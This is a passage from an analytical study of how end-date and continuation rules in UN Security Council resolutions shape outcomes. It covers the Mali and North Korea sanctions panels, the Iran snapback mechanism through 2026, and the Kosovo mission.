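The default rules seldom change, but the regimes on the list can. Each of the first six needed another vote during 2026, and Haiti's and Yemen's were not due until October and November. Anyone relying on the table for late 2026 should check that all six were renewed.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Sudan in 2005 without an end date, so they would continue unless it voted to lift them. According to Security Council Report's *Sudan Sanctions* (2024), the Council added a sunset clause on 8 March 2023, which meant the sanctions would end unless renewed. It did so in the same resolution that renewed the mandate of the panel of experts for another year. Sudan's government wanted the sanctions lifted and had support on the Council. The sanctions' supporters probably accepted the clause partly because they needed a vote to keep the panel.

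Under a lapse rule, sanctions can also end without a veto, because renewing them takes nine votes. In May 2025 the Council renewed its sanctions on South Sudan, including the arms embargo, by nine votes to none with six abstentions, so one more abstention would have ended them.

### Mali, 2023

The Council set up the Mali regime in 2017, at the Malian government's request, to put pressure on anyone who obstructed a 2015 peace agreement with armed groups in the north. The regime allowed asset freezes and travel bans for a year at a time. Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023) explains that the Council made little use of these measures. It listed eight people, all from northern Mali, and made its last additions in December 2019.

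By 2023, soldiers had taken power in Mali, brought in fighters from the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and told the United Nations peacekeeping mission to leave by the end of the year. In June 2022 they had revoked the visas of the panel of experts that reported on the sanctions. In its August 2023 report, the panel accused Malian troops and foreign personnel, presumably from Wagner, of sexual violence during joint operations, and said the violence appeared to be "systematic".

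That month Mali asked the Council to end the regime. It argued in its letter that it had requested the sanctions because fighting had resumed between the parties to the agreement, that this reason no longer existed, and that the panel was hostile and biased. The Council's three African members at the time, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, disagreed. Clashes between the parties had started again, and the three members thought the Council should not remove a safeguard for the agreement.

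France and the United Arab Emirates drafted the renewal and tried to keep it short to avoid a confrontation with Mali. They left out language on human rights and sexual violence that several members wanted to restore. The final text, which the Council issued as *France and United Arab Emirates* (2023), acknowledged Mali's request and declared the Council ready to modify, suspend or lift the measures at any time. The Emirates also suggested changing the duration and the number of experts. Russia then put forward its own draft hours before the vote.

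| Draft | Sanctions | Panel of experts | Votes on 30 August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and the United Arab Emirates | Renewed to 31 August 2024 | Extended to 30 September 2024 | 13 for, Russia against, China abstaining |
| Russia | Renewed for one final year | Dissolved at once | Russia for, Japan against, 13 abstaining |

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that it was pointless to impose guardianship on a country whose authorities did not want it. The American representative, Robert Wood, replied that Russia wanted to end the panel to suppress its findings about Wagner. He also criticised Russia for proposing to renew the sanctions for only six months, although Security Council Report and the United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council's Failure* give the term as a year. Before the vote on his own draft, Nebenzia warned that if it failed, Russia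 would not discuss any further resolution on the matter. The draft failed, and The New Arab's *UN sanctions in Mali to end after Russia vetoes renewal* reported that the regime would expire the next day.

Fourteen of the fifteen members had voted for a text that would have kept the asset freeze and the travel ban in place. The fifteenth, China, said it supported the content of Russia's draft but had not received instructions from its capital in time for the vote. No member had proposed ending the sanctions at once, but they ended because Russia preferred that to keeping them with a panel, and the other side preferred it to one last year of sanctions without a panel.

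The members that abstained could have kept the sanctions in place by giving Russia's draft the eight more votes it needed. Wood justified letting it fail by saying that the sanctions would be ineffective without the panel. Accepting the draft would also have shown Russia that it could remove monitors it disliked by threatening to veto a renewal. The sanctions list had only eight names, so there was also little to lose by letting it end.

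Under a continuation rule, the same disagreement would have left the sanctions in force, because Mali's supporters would have needed nine votes to end them and thirteen members had just voted to extend them. The panel would also have continued if its mandate had been open-ended. Many people would regard that as a poor outcome too, because the regime was originally based on the consent of Mali's government, which had asked for the sanctions but now wanted them to end. The three African members, however, did not think Mali's objection was decisive.

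The lapse probably did little to weaken the peace agreement. Fighting had resumed before the veto, and the military government formally abandoned the agreement in January 2024. Keeping eight bank accounts frozen would hardly have prevented that. The end of the panel's reporting was the larger loss. Wood called the panel the only United Nations mechanism that would be left to monitor abuses after the peacekeepers left. That overstated the case, because the Human Rights Council kept its own independent expert on Mali, but the panel was the body that reported to the Security Council.

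### North Korea, 2024

The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in Resolution 1718 of October 2006, after its first nuclear test, and has since extended them to most of the country's trade. None of these sanctions has an end date. The Council created the Panel of Experts in 2009, after the second nuclear test. According to CSIS's *Russia's Veto*, the Panel tracked North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, breaches of the arms embargo and, most recently, 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies. The Panel's mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it.

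The 2024 renewal was due at the end of April. According to Security Council Report (2024), Russia apparently proposed a sunset clause during the negotiations that would have required the Council to renew the whole sanctions regime every year. China wanted the sanctions committee to report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90. A majority of the other members opposed most of these proposals, and the United States, which drafted the text, left them out but made some concessions. Malta's representative said the final draft made the Panel's midterm report confidential and linked the renewal to a broader discussion of sanctions and dialogue.

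On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that Russia's representative said the sanctions regime was "losing its relevance", objected that it was open-ended and called for the Council to review it openly. According to the same report, South Korea's representative said that Russia had asked for a one-year sunset clause on the entire regime, tied to the renewal of the Panel. After the vote Russia's foreign ministry blamed Western states for the end of the Panel because they had rejected Russia's proposals for sunset clauses, as NK News' *Russia calls sanctions panel an 'obedient tool' of North Korea's foes* reported.

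Russia's complaint was partly mistaken. Its representative claimed that only North Korea was under open-ended sanctions with no provision for altering them, but several other regimes have no end date, including those on Libya, the Taliban and Al-Qaida. In Resolution 1718, the Council also said it was ready to change, suspend or lift the measures depending on North Korea's compliance. China's representative called for the use of this "reversal clause" and argued that sanctions should not be indefinite. But the clause has no effect without a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. On that point Russia and China were making the same objection as Caron, and they were now in the position that France and Russia had been in over Iraq.

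The United Nations sanctions on North Korea had no end date, and a one-year clause would have let Russia end all of them by itself in the spring of 2025. In exchange, the other members would have kept the Panel for one more year, after which Russia could have ended that as well. This would have been a bad trade even if they had trusted Russia's motives, and they did not. The United States pointed out that the Panel had begun in the past year to report on Russia's own violations. Britain and South Korea linked the veto to the North Korean arms that Russia was using in Ukraine, and South Korea compared it to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

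Malta raised a more general objection, that the Council should keep the design of the sanctions separate from the mandate of the people who monitor them. The principle seems sound, since monitors will find it hard to be independent if their jobs depend on a bargain over policy. But it was unrealistic to expect the Council to follow it. Whenever one side needs a vote, the other can ask for something in return, and the Sudan resolution of the previous year had combined both questions.

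The Council might have been able to compromise between an annual sunset clause and none, either by setting an end date five or ten years away or by using Caron's modified voting clause. Caron's clause would have addressed the complaint that the sanctions could never end, but it would have given Russia little in practice because most of the Council still supported the sanctions. Nobody appears to have proposed either option.

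Russia later made a softer offer. At a General Assembly debate on the veto on 11 April, it announced a draft that would extend the Panel for a year and declare that the Council had to decide on "updating the parameters" of the sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). This counts somewhat against the view that Russia just wanted the Panel gone, although a state risks little by making an offer that the other side is nearly certain to refuse. The Panel's mandate expired on 30 April without an agreement.

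The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* notes that the sanctions committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, continued its work and that states remained legally bound to apply the sanctions. But the committee decides by consensus, so Russia can also block it from adding names to the list. 38 North's *After Russia's Veto* (2024) observes that, before the Panel ended, Russia, and at least in part China, had already stopped complying with many of the sanctions and had blocked new resolutions since 2022. We therefore can't attribute every later breach to the loss of the monitors.

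### Monitoring without the Council

In October 2024 eleven countries announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, and its second, in October 2025, covered cyberattacks and North Korean technology workers abroad.

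The new team has no mandate from the Council. The Panel's reports went to the Council and were published as United Nations documents, and the Council had urged all states to cooperate with the Panel's enquiries. The new team can ask other states for information, but those states have no comparable reason to answer. This matters most in ports and banking centres outside the eleven countries, because much of the evasion passes through them.

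The new team also has no Russian or Chinese members. The Panel had an expert from each of the five permanent members, which made it hard to dismiss its findings as American ones. That arrangement also had drawbacks. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the Panel to alter a report, and experts who must agree on a text sometimes settle for a weaker one. The new team can publish what its members agree on about Russia without Russia's approval, but its findings will probably be less persuasive to governments that did not already accept them.

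Its one clear advantage is that no permanent member can close it down, because the Council does not have to renew it. It can continue for as long as its members pay for it.

### Two vetoes in one regime

Both default rules applied in the North Korea case. The sanctions continued unless the Council voted to lift them, while the Panel's mandate ended unless the Council voted to renew it. Acting alone, the United States could block any resolution to lift the sanctions and Russia could block any resolution to renew the Panel, and neither could undo what the other had done. As a result, the sanctions stayed in force, but the Council lost the Panel, which had reported violations to it. In Mali, the sanctions and the panel both had end dates, so a single Russian veto ended both.

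Iraq's oil-for-food programme had also combined the two rules, but France and Russia had little to gain from ending it by a veto. Russia had more to gain over North Korea, because it was by then buying arms that the sanctions prohibited. The lapse left Russia's legal duties unchanged, but fewer people remained to report on whether it observed them.

The Mali panel, too, had criticised a partner of the Russian government shortly before the veto. Russia said both panels were biased, and most of the evidence about its motives comes from its opponents. Russia's own draft resolution on Mali is better evidence of those motives, because it would have kept the sanctions and abolished only the panel. A body that reports on breaches seems most likely to have its renewal vetoed when it reports on a state with a veto or that state's partners, which is also when the other members most need it.

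A long record of renewals is therefore a poor guide to the next vote. The Council renewed the North Korea Panel fourteen times in a row, unanimously according to the United States. If each of the five permanent members had had a 10% chance of blocking each renewal, as in the earlier worked example, the probability of fourteen renewals would have been 0.9^70, or about 0.06%. For an even chance, each member's probability of blocking would have had to be about 1% per vote. The risk was low while no permanent member bought North Korean arms and rose sharply once one did, so the Panel's record made it look much safer in 2023 than it was.

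The regimes on Libya, the Taliban, al-Shabaab, and Islamic State and Al-Qaida have the same structure, with sanctions that continue and monitors whose mandates expire. The Council could remove this weakness by letting monitors serve for as long as the sanctions last. Dismissing them would then require a vote that any permanent member could veto. A useless or partisan panel would be just as hard to remove, which is presumably one reason governments prefer short mandates. A more modest remedy is a longer term, which the Council already uses for the team that monitors the sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida. With a three-year mandate instead of a yearly one, a permanent member has fewer chances to seek concessions by threatening to block renewal.

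## Iran: a resolution that any one party could undo

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. Their sanctions, like those on North Korea, had no end date. By 2015 Iran was ready to accept limits on the programme in return for relief. But if the Council lifted the sanctions and Iran then broke its promises, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. So the negotiators let a single government undo the relief.

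On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Six days later the Council unanimously endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015). Paragraphs 7 to 15 of the resolution cover how the old sanctions would end and how they could return through a procedure that became known as snapback.

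### How snapback worked

Under paragraph 7, the old resolutions ended without another vote as soon as the Council received a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that Iran had taken a list of agreed steps. The report arrived on 16 January 2016 and the old provisions ended the same day, according to the official the Council had appointed to follow the resolution's implementation (UN Security Council, 2016). Some restrictions, including those on arms and missiles, continued for fixed periods.

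A participant with a complaint began with the deal's dispute procedure. A joint commission of the participants had fifteen days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then had another fifteen days, and the commission had up to five more days to consider the board's non-binding opinion. In paragraph 10 of the resolution, the Council encouraged the participants to use this procedure.

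Under paragraph 11, any participating state could notify the Council of an issue that it believed to be "significant non-performance of commitments under the JCPOA". The Council then had thirty days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Under paragraph 13, the notifying state could stop the process by telling the Council within the thirty days that the participants had resolved the issue.

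If the Council did not adopt the draft, whether because the draft failed or because the Council never voted on it, the old resolutions applied again under paragraph 12 from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Paragraphs 14 and 15 offered companies some protection, since the returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier. But those contracts had to be consistent with the old resolutions as well as with the deal. On a strict reading, that left little protection for business that only the deal had made legal.

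Under paragraph 8, the whole resolution would expire ten years after the deal's Adoption Day of 18 October 2015. The old sanctions could then no longer return, and the Council would close its file on Iran's nuclear programme. Under paragraph 9, none of this would happen if the old sanctions had already come back.

The default rule therefore depended on whether a state had given notice:

| Stage | What happens if the Council takes no decision | What one permanent member can block |
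|---|---|---|
| After the IAEA's report, with no notice | Sanctions stay lifted | New sanctions |
| The thirty days after a notice | The old sanctions return | A resolution to keep them lifted |
| After the old sanctions return | They stay in force with no end date | A resolution to lift them again |
| After ten years with no notice | Resolution 2231 expires and the old sanctions cannot return | New sanctions |

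If the Council had simply lifted the sanctions for ten years, ending the relief early would have required a new resolution. Russia or China could have used a reverse veto to block it, much as the United States and Britain protected the embargo on Iraq. Snapback removed that power. After a notice, the Council votes on whether to keep the relief, so a permanent member that wants the sanctions back only has to veto the draft.

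A state with both the right to give notice and a veto controls the whole process. Britain could give notice and then veto the draft that would have cancelled the notice's effect. Germany had no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member to veto the draft, or the draft to fall short of nine votes. As a participating state, Iran could also give notice, but it had no apparent reason to seek sanctions on itself. The European Union could not give notice because it was a participant but not a state. Galbraith suggests that this hardly mattered, since Britain, France and Germany, all EU members at the time, could each do so.

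The restored sanctions would have no end date, so the United States, Britain or France could use a reverse veto to keep them. Any one of these governments could end the relief in a month, but all five permanent members would have to accept lifting the sanctions again. This gave Iran a strong reason to keep to the deal. It also made the relief worth less to Iran and to foreign companies considering investing there, because they could lose it through no fault of their own.

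### Galbraith's three design choices

Galbraith calls a clause of this kind a trigger termination, meaning one that lets an actor other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Its drafters have to decide who may act, by what standard, and how long the termination takes. The Council had used such clauses a few times before, with different choices:

| Clause | Who may act | By what standard | How fast |
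|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1021 (1995), ending an arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia | Secretary-General | Reports that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia have signed the Dayton peace accords | After a fixed period |
| Resolution 1267 (1999), ending sanctions on the Taliban | Secretary-General | Reports that the Taliban have handed over Osama bin Laden | On the report |
| Resolution 2231, paragraph 7, ending the old sanctions on Iran | IAEA | Reports that Iran has taken the agreed steps | On the report |
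| Resolution 2231, paragraphs 11 and 12, ending the relief | Any participating state | Believes that there is significant non-performance | After thirty days |

The Secretary-General and the IAEA report facts that others can check, while snapback depends on one government's belief about another's conduct. Galbraith found no earlier resolution that let individual states end it.

She argues that such clauses, like sunset clauses, make agreement easier because a doubtful permanent member need not fear a reverse veto. A sunset clause makes that member wait until a set date, but a trigger lets it act as soon as the conditions are met. The trigger also gives the member more influence in the meantime, because those who carry out the resolution know that the member can end it. Members that strongly support the resolution may accept the clause to get the resolution adopted.

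The United States held a reverse veto over the old sanctions on Iran, so it could have refused to lift them. In August 2015 President Obama defended the deal to the American public by saying that the country could "trigger snapback on our own". Without that power, his administration would probably have found it much harder to accept sanctions relief.

Galbraith thinks a trigger is lawful only if it has adequate protection against arbitrary use, which can come from the choice of actor, the standard the actor must meet, or both. The Secretary-General has duties to the whole organisation, and a Council majority needs support from different kinds of states, so either may have wide discretion. A single state is more likely to act arbitrarily, so it needs a stricter standard. In her view, snapback passes this test "with little room to spare", because the state giving notice must at least believe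 in good faith that there has been significant non-performance.

She adds that if the notifying state demonstrably lacked that belief, other states could treat the notice as ineffective and decline to apply the old sanctions. This safeguard depends on each state's own judgement, and Galbraith doesn't say who would settle a disagreement about whether the belief was genuine.

Caron proposed a modified voting clause to move power from the permanent members to the Council as a whole. Galbraith writes that snapback stands "in stark contrast" to this, because any one permanent member can use it. In effect, a permanent member keeps its ordinary veto after the resolution has passed, subject to the standard and the thirty-day wait. She still prefers snapback to a reverse veto, which a member can use at once and for any reason. But she recommends that later clauses should usually be harder to activate,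 for instance by requiring two permanent members to act together and setting a longer delay.

In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the Council said that the provisions of the Iran deal should not be treated as a precedent for any other state or for principles of international law.

Galbraith also expected states to use discretionary triggers rarely, because acting alone is politically damaging and governments tend to prefer the status quo. She was only partly right. No state gave notice for more than four years after sanctions relief began. The United States then gave notice in 2020, and three European governments did in 2025. Other members disputed the notice both times.

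### The American notice of 2020

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, and his administration restored American sanctions on Iran. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in response.

Resolution 2231 included an arms embargo due to expire in October 2020. That August the United States asked the Council to extend it indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while Russia and China voted against and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later, on 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran, a step that would bring back all of the old sanctions, including an arms embargo with no end date.

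The American case rested on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which names the United States among the "JCPOA participants". No provision removes a state from the list if it leaves the deal. On this reading, the United States kept the right to give notice under the resolution even if it left the deal.

Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected the notice, including Britain, France and Germany, which shared many of the American concerns about Iran. They replied that the United States had stopped participating and so was no longer a participant. The American government had itself described its 2018 decision as ending its participation. Russia also relied on the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, in which the Court reasoned that a party that disowns its obligations under an agreement cannot keep its rights under that agreement.

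The American argument had some basis, because the drafters had listed the states by name and apparently had not considered what would happen if one of them left. But the right to give notice existed to address breaches of the deal, and the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions two years earlier. Its reading would have let it enforce a deal under which it no longer had any obligations.

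Members that rejected the notice also had to decide whether to use the procedure it was supposed to start. If they proposed a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, they would seem to accept that the thirty days were running, and the United States could veto the draft. Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it was not in a position to take further action, Niger did the same in September, and the Council never voted.

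Because sanctions return if the Council does nothing, the United States declared in September that they were back in force, but almost nobody else agreed. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he could not act while the matter was uncertain, so the United Nations did not restore the old sanctions committee or its experts. According to a report to the UN Security Council, the remaining participants considered Resolution 2231 "fully in force" and looked ahead to a possible American return to the deal. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the notice.

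### The European notice of 2025

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025), they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the deal's limit. Several hundred kilograms of it, enriched to 60%, had been unaccounted for since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. The three countries also cited advanced centrifuges, production at prohibited sites and Iran's reduced cooperation with inspectors.

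The sunset clause determined the timing. Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October, and a notice needed thirty days to take effect, so the three governments would permanently lose the power if they waited much past mid-September. They had offered to extend the resolution if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not accept. Without the end date, the three could have kept the threat in reserve for longer, although it is hard to know whether that would have changed Iran's position.

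On 8 September South Korea, which held the Council presidency, submitted the draft to continue the relief. Two days later the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections, but Iran had accepted no deadlines, and the agreement apparently did not satisfy the three European states. The Council voted on the South Korean draft on 19 September (Security Council Report gives the date as the 18th). On 26 September it voted on a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026.

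Both votes had the same result. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Each draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not need their vetoes.

The outcome depended on whether the Council was voting to impose sanctions or to continue relief. Under the ordinary rule, the nine members that opposed further relief would have had just enough votes to impose sanctions, but Russia or China would have vetoed the resolution. Under snapback, continuing the relief needed nine votes and got four. A sunset clause would have worked against the sanctions' supporters in this case, because the old sanctions could not return after 18 October.

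Russia voted for South Korea's draft but said it was taking part only to support sanctions relief and did not recognise the snapback notice. Members faced the same difficulty in 2020 and stayed out of the procedure altogether. RFE/RL (2025) reported that after the second vote Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyansky, denied that snapback had happened or ever would.

Under the clause, the old resolutions applied again from 00:00 GMT on 28 September 2025. Among other things, they froze Iranian assets abroad, banned arms deals with Iran and penalised work on its ballistic missiles.

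### Whether the European notice was valid

In a letter of 2 September, China, Iran and Russia had argued that the Europeans lost the right to give notice by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping national sanctions that the deal required them to lift. They also argued that the Europeans had not exhausted the dispute procedure. Another letter, which the UN (2025) circulated, similarly argued that the process had to start with one participant referring the issue under the deal.

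The objection about procedure has some support in the deal, which the Council annexed to Resolution 2231. The deal required a state giving notice to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. But the Europeans had started that procedure in January 2020, and by 2025 it had clearly failed to resolve the matter. Paragraph 11 of the resolution does not make the procedure a condition for giving notice, and paragraph 10 only encourages its use.

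The objection about standing resembles the one that defeated the United States in 2020, but the facts support it less well, because Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. They had kept some sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023, and said they did so in response to Iran's own breaches. If any lapse cancelled a state's right to complain, few participants in a ten-year agreement would still have that right when they needed it.

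Iran's best argument may be that its conduct did not count as non-performance. In the deal the parties recorded Iran's statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", so Iran could say it had only done what it had warned it would do. But the other parties recorded the statement without agreeing that Iran would be entitled to act on it. Snapback also depended on what the notifying state believed, and given the size of the stockpile, it is hard to argue that the Europeans did not sincerely believe Iran was breaking the limits.

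The European case therefore seems considerably stronger than the American one, though the Russian and Chinese arguments have some substance. If the notice was valid, the sanctions returned in September and paragraph 8 never took effect. Otherwise, paragraph 8 applied on 18 October 2025, ending Resolution 2231 and any chance of bringing the old sanctions back. The Europeans could not fix a defective notice by giving a second one, because by then the time had run out.

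### The committee and its experts in 2026

The old sanctions came with a committee of all fifteen Council members and a Panel of Experts that reported on breaches. In September 2025 Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback's success by whether the United States and the Europeans recreated the panel. They did not, so snapback failed by that measure.

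The committee and the panel returned under different default rules. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The panel had always needed renewal, most recently in *Resolution 2224* (2015), which extended it to July 2016. Resolution 2224 ended under paragraph 7 of Resolution 2231 but was not on the list of resolutions that would return. The panel therefore came back under Resolution 1929 (2010), which had created it for one year, and its new mandate ran out in late September 2026.

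It never had any members. The Secretariat proposed eight candidates in April 2026, but China and Russia rejected them, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). They also opposed an American request to update entries on the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee decides by consensus, so either country could block the appointments and the update without a formal veto.

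The committee also had no chair. Council members allocate the chairs of all subsidiary bodies in one package, and the argument over Iran kept them from agreeing on the 2026 package. In March, the United States, which held the presidency, took on the chair's functions and proposed a report on the committee's work. China and Russia objected and blocked the Council's programme for the month.

The sanctions' supporters did better on procedural questions, where the veto does not apply. Russia asked for a vote on the agenda of the March meeting, arguing that the item no longer existed. The Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. In June, according to the UN transcript, Britain again argued that snapback had been completed and that the Council should not be prevented from discussing it. The majority could therefore hold meetings about the sanctions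 committee's work, but the committee itself was almost inactive. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported in September that it had not met in the year since its return.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 made compromise less likely. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council for breaching its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. China, Niger and Russia voted against.

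On 17 September the United States put forward a draft to extend the panel for a year. Eleven members voted for it and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft had no legal basis. *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, from Iran's Mehr News, reports his argument that the old resolutions had never returned and that the committee was illegitimate. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, replied that the experts would have reported on prohibited defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain made a similar accusation, pointing to Russia's use of Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine.

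The vote closely resembled the one that ended the North Korea panel in 2024. One difference is that Russia accepted that the sanctions on North Korea were in force and objected to their having no end date, whereas Russia and China deny that any United Nations sanctions on Iran remain. After the vote, Britain insisted that the sanctions were still binding on every member state. France said it would study how to enforce them, and NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) suggests that the sanctions' supporters might set up a monitoring team outside the United Nations, as they did for North Korea.

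The disagreement remained unchanged at the end of October 2026. On 27 October the Council voted again on whether the subject was on its agenda, then heard from the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports an eleven-to-two vote, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Grossi said that Iran had still not given inspectors the access they needed to verify about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

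### A trigger without a judge

A trigger with conditions is harder to apply than a sunset clause, which depends only on a date. States can dispute whether a state has met the conditions, and Resolution 2231 did not appoint anyone to decide. The Council could have confirmed or rejected the European notice in a new resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed a confirmation, and Britain, France or the United States would have vetoed a rejection. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without facing a veto. The opinion might influence undecided governments, but it would not bind states that disagreed with it.

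In practice, the outcome depended on how many governments accepted each notice and on what the Secretariat did. In 2020 almost every member rejected the American notice, the Secretary-General did nothing and sanctions relief continued. In 2025 a majority accepted the European notice, and the Secretariat proposed experts for the restored panel. A majority can get the United Nations' staff to treat sanctions as in force, but it can't make Russia and China apply them, and both had reasons to trade with Iran in ways that the old resolutions restrict.

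Galbraith's safeguard against bad faith has the same limit. If each state may disregard a notice it considers improper, states can protect themselves against abuse, but they can also disregard a notice simply because they dislike the result. Britain raised the same problem in 1979 when it claimed that it could decide for itself when the Rhodesia sanctions had ended, but the other members could settle that dispute by a vote. No such vote could succeed after a disputed snapback.

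Her legal test also contains some tension. She wants a stricter standard when a single state can trigger the mechanism, to guard against arbitrary use, but every added condition gives opponents another ground for calling the notice invalid. A clause that allowed named states to end the relief by letter, without giving reasons, would have left much less to argue about in 2025. It would also have been more open to abuse, and Iran would have had little reason to accept it.

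The other trigger in Resolution 2231 caused no comparable dispute. In January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps, and the old sanctions ended that day. An outside agency with its own inspectors can make such a finding more credibly than a party to the dispute. But all the participants wanted that result, and they might not have accepted an unwelcome report as readily.

Counting votes would have avoided the question of standing too. Under Caron's modified voting clause, with a threshold of twelve, the Americans would have had two votes in 2020, judging by the arms embargo vote, and the Europeans nine in 2025. The relief would have survived both attempts. With a threshold of nine, the Europeans would just have succeeded, and Russia and China would have had fewer grounds to deny it. (Members might of course have voted differently if their votes had decided the matter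 on their own.)

Drafters who want a single state to be able to act could at least specify what happens to that right when the state leaves the agreement, which would have settled the 2020 dispute. They could also name someone, such as the Secretary-General or a group of judges, to certify that a notice meets the conditions. The appointment would have to be complete before any dispute arose. If members could still block it afterwards, as China and Russia blocked the panel's eight experts, the state that expected to lose would have a strong reason to block it.

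## Kosovo, Lebanon and Gaza: missions with and without end dates

When a mission's mandate lapses, its soldiers, police officers or administrators have to leave, and the people they protected or governed must manage with whatever replaces them. The Security Council nevertheless puts end dates on most of its missions. The mission in Kosovo is the main recent exception, and the United States has so far been unable to close it. The mandate in Lebanon did have an end date, and the United States forced that mission to close even though the host government wanted to keep it.

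### Kosovo: twelve months, then indefinitely

In 1999 Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. NATO bombed Yugoslavia that spring to stop its campaign against Kosovo's Albanian majority, and in June the Yugoslav government agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. On 10 June the Council adopted *Resolution 1244* (1999) by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. It provided for a civil presence to administer the province and a security presence. The first became the United Nations mission UNMIK, and the second was the NATO-led force KFOR. Paragraph 19 gave both a first term of twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise".

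The twelve-month period had no practical effect, because the Council took no decision in June 2000 and both presences continued. The Western governments behind the resolution had reason to avoid a renewal date, because China had ended the United Nations mission in neighbouring Macedonia with a veto less than four months before the resolution was adopted. The Council had used the opposite formula for the force it created in Lebanon in 1978, which would end after six months unless the Council decided to continue it.

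The Council intended UNMIK to be temporary. It told the mission to promote self-government in Kosovo "pending a final settlement" and eventually to oversee the handover of authority to institutions set up under that settlement. But the mandate would end only if the Council made a new decision to end it, so a settlement would not close the mission by itself, even if every government agreed that one had been reached.

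In 2007 the United Nations envoy Martti Ahtisaari proposed independence for Kosovo under international supervision, with UNMIK closing after a 120-day transition. The United States and its European allies drafted several versions of a resolution to replace Resolution 1244. Russia threatened a veto, and the sponsors gave up in July without calling a vote. As with the embargo on Iraq, the threat of a reverse veto was enough to keep the existing resolution in force.

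Kosovo's assembly declared independence on 17 February 2008. The United States, Britain and France recognised the new state almost at once, while Russia and China still do not. The continuation rule kept UNMIK's mandate in force, but the mission's role shrank. Under Resolution 1244, UNMIK was to run the civil administration only "where and as long as required", which gave the Secretary-General some room to act without a vote. He reduced the mission from several thousand staff to a few hundred, and in December 2008 a European Union mission took over most of its work on police and courts.

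Serbia persuaded the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful. In its advisory opinion of July 2010, the Court found by ten votes to four that the declaration had not violated international law. It also found that Resolution 1244 had still been in force when Kosovo declared independence, because the resolution had no termination clause and the Security Council had not repealed it. The Court saw these findings as compatible because it read the resolution as creating an interim administration without reserving the final decision on Kosovo's status for the Council. It also concluded that the people who declared independence had not acted as one of the institutions set up under that administration.

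The opinion gives limited support to Caron's conclusion that a resolution without an end date continues until the Council ends it. The opinion is not binding, and paragraph 19 of Resolution 1244 was unusually clear on the point. The opinion also shows that a change in the facts matters little under a continuation rule. Many governments regard independence as the final settlement that the resolution anticipated, yet UNMIK still has its mandate.

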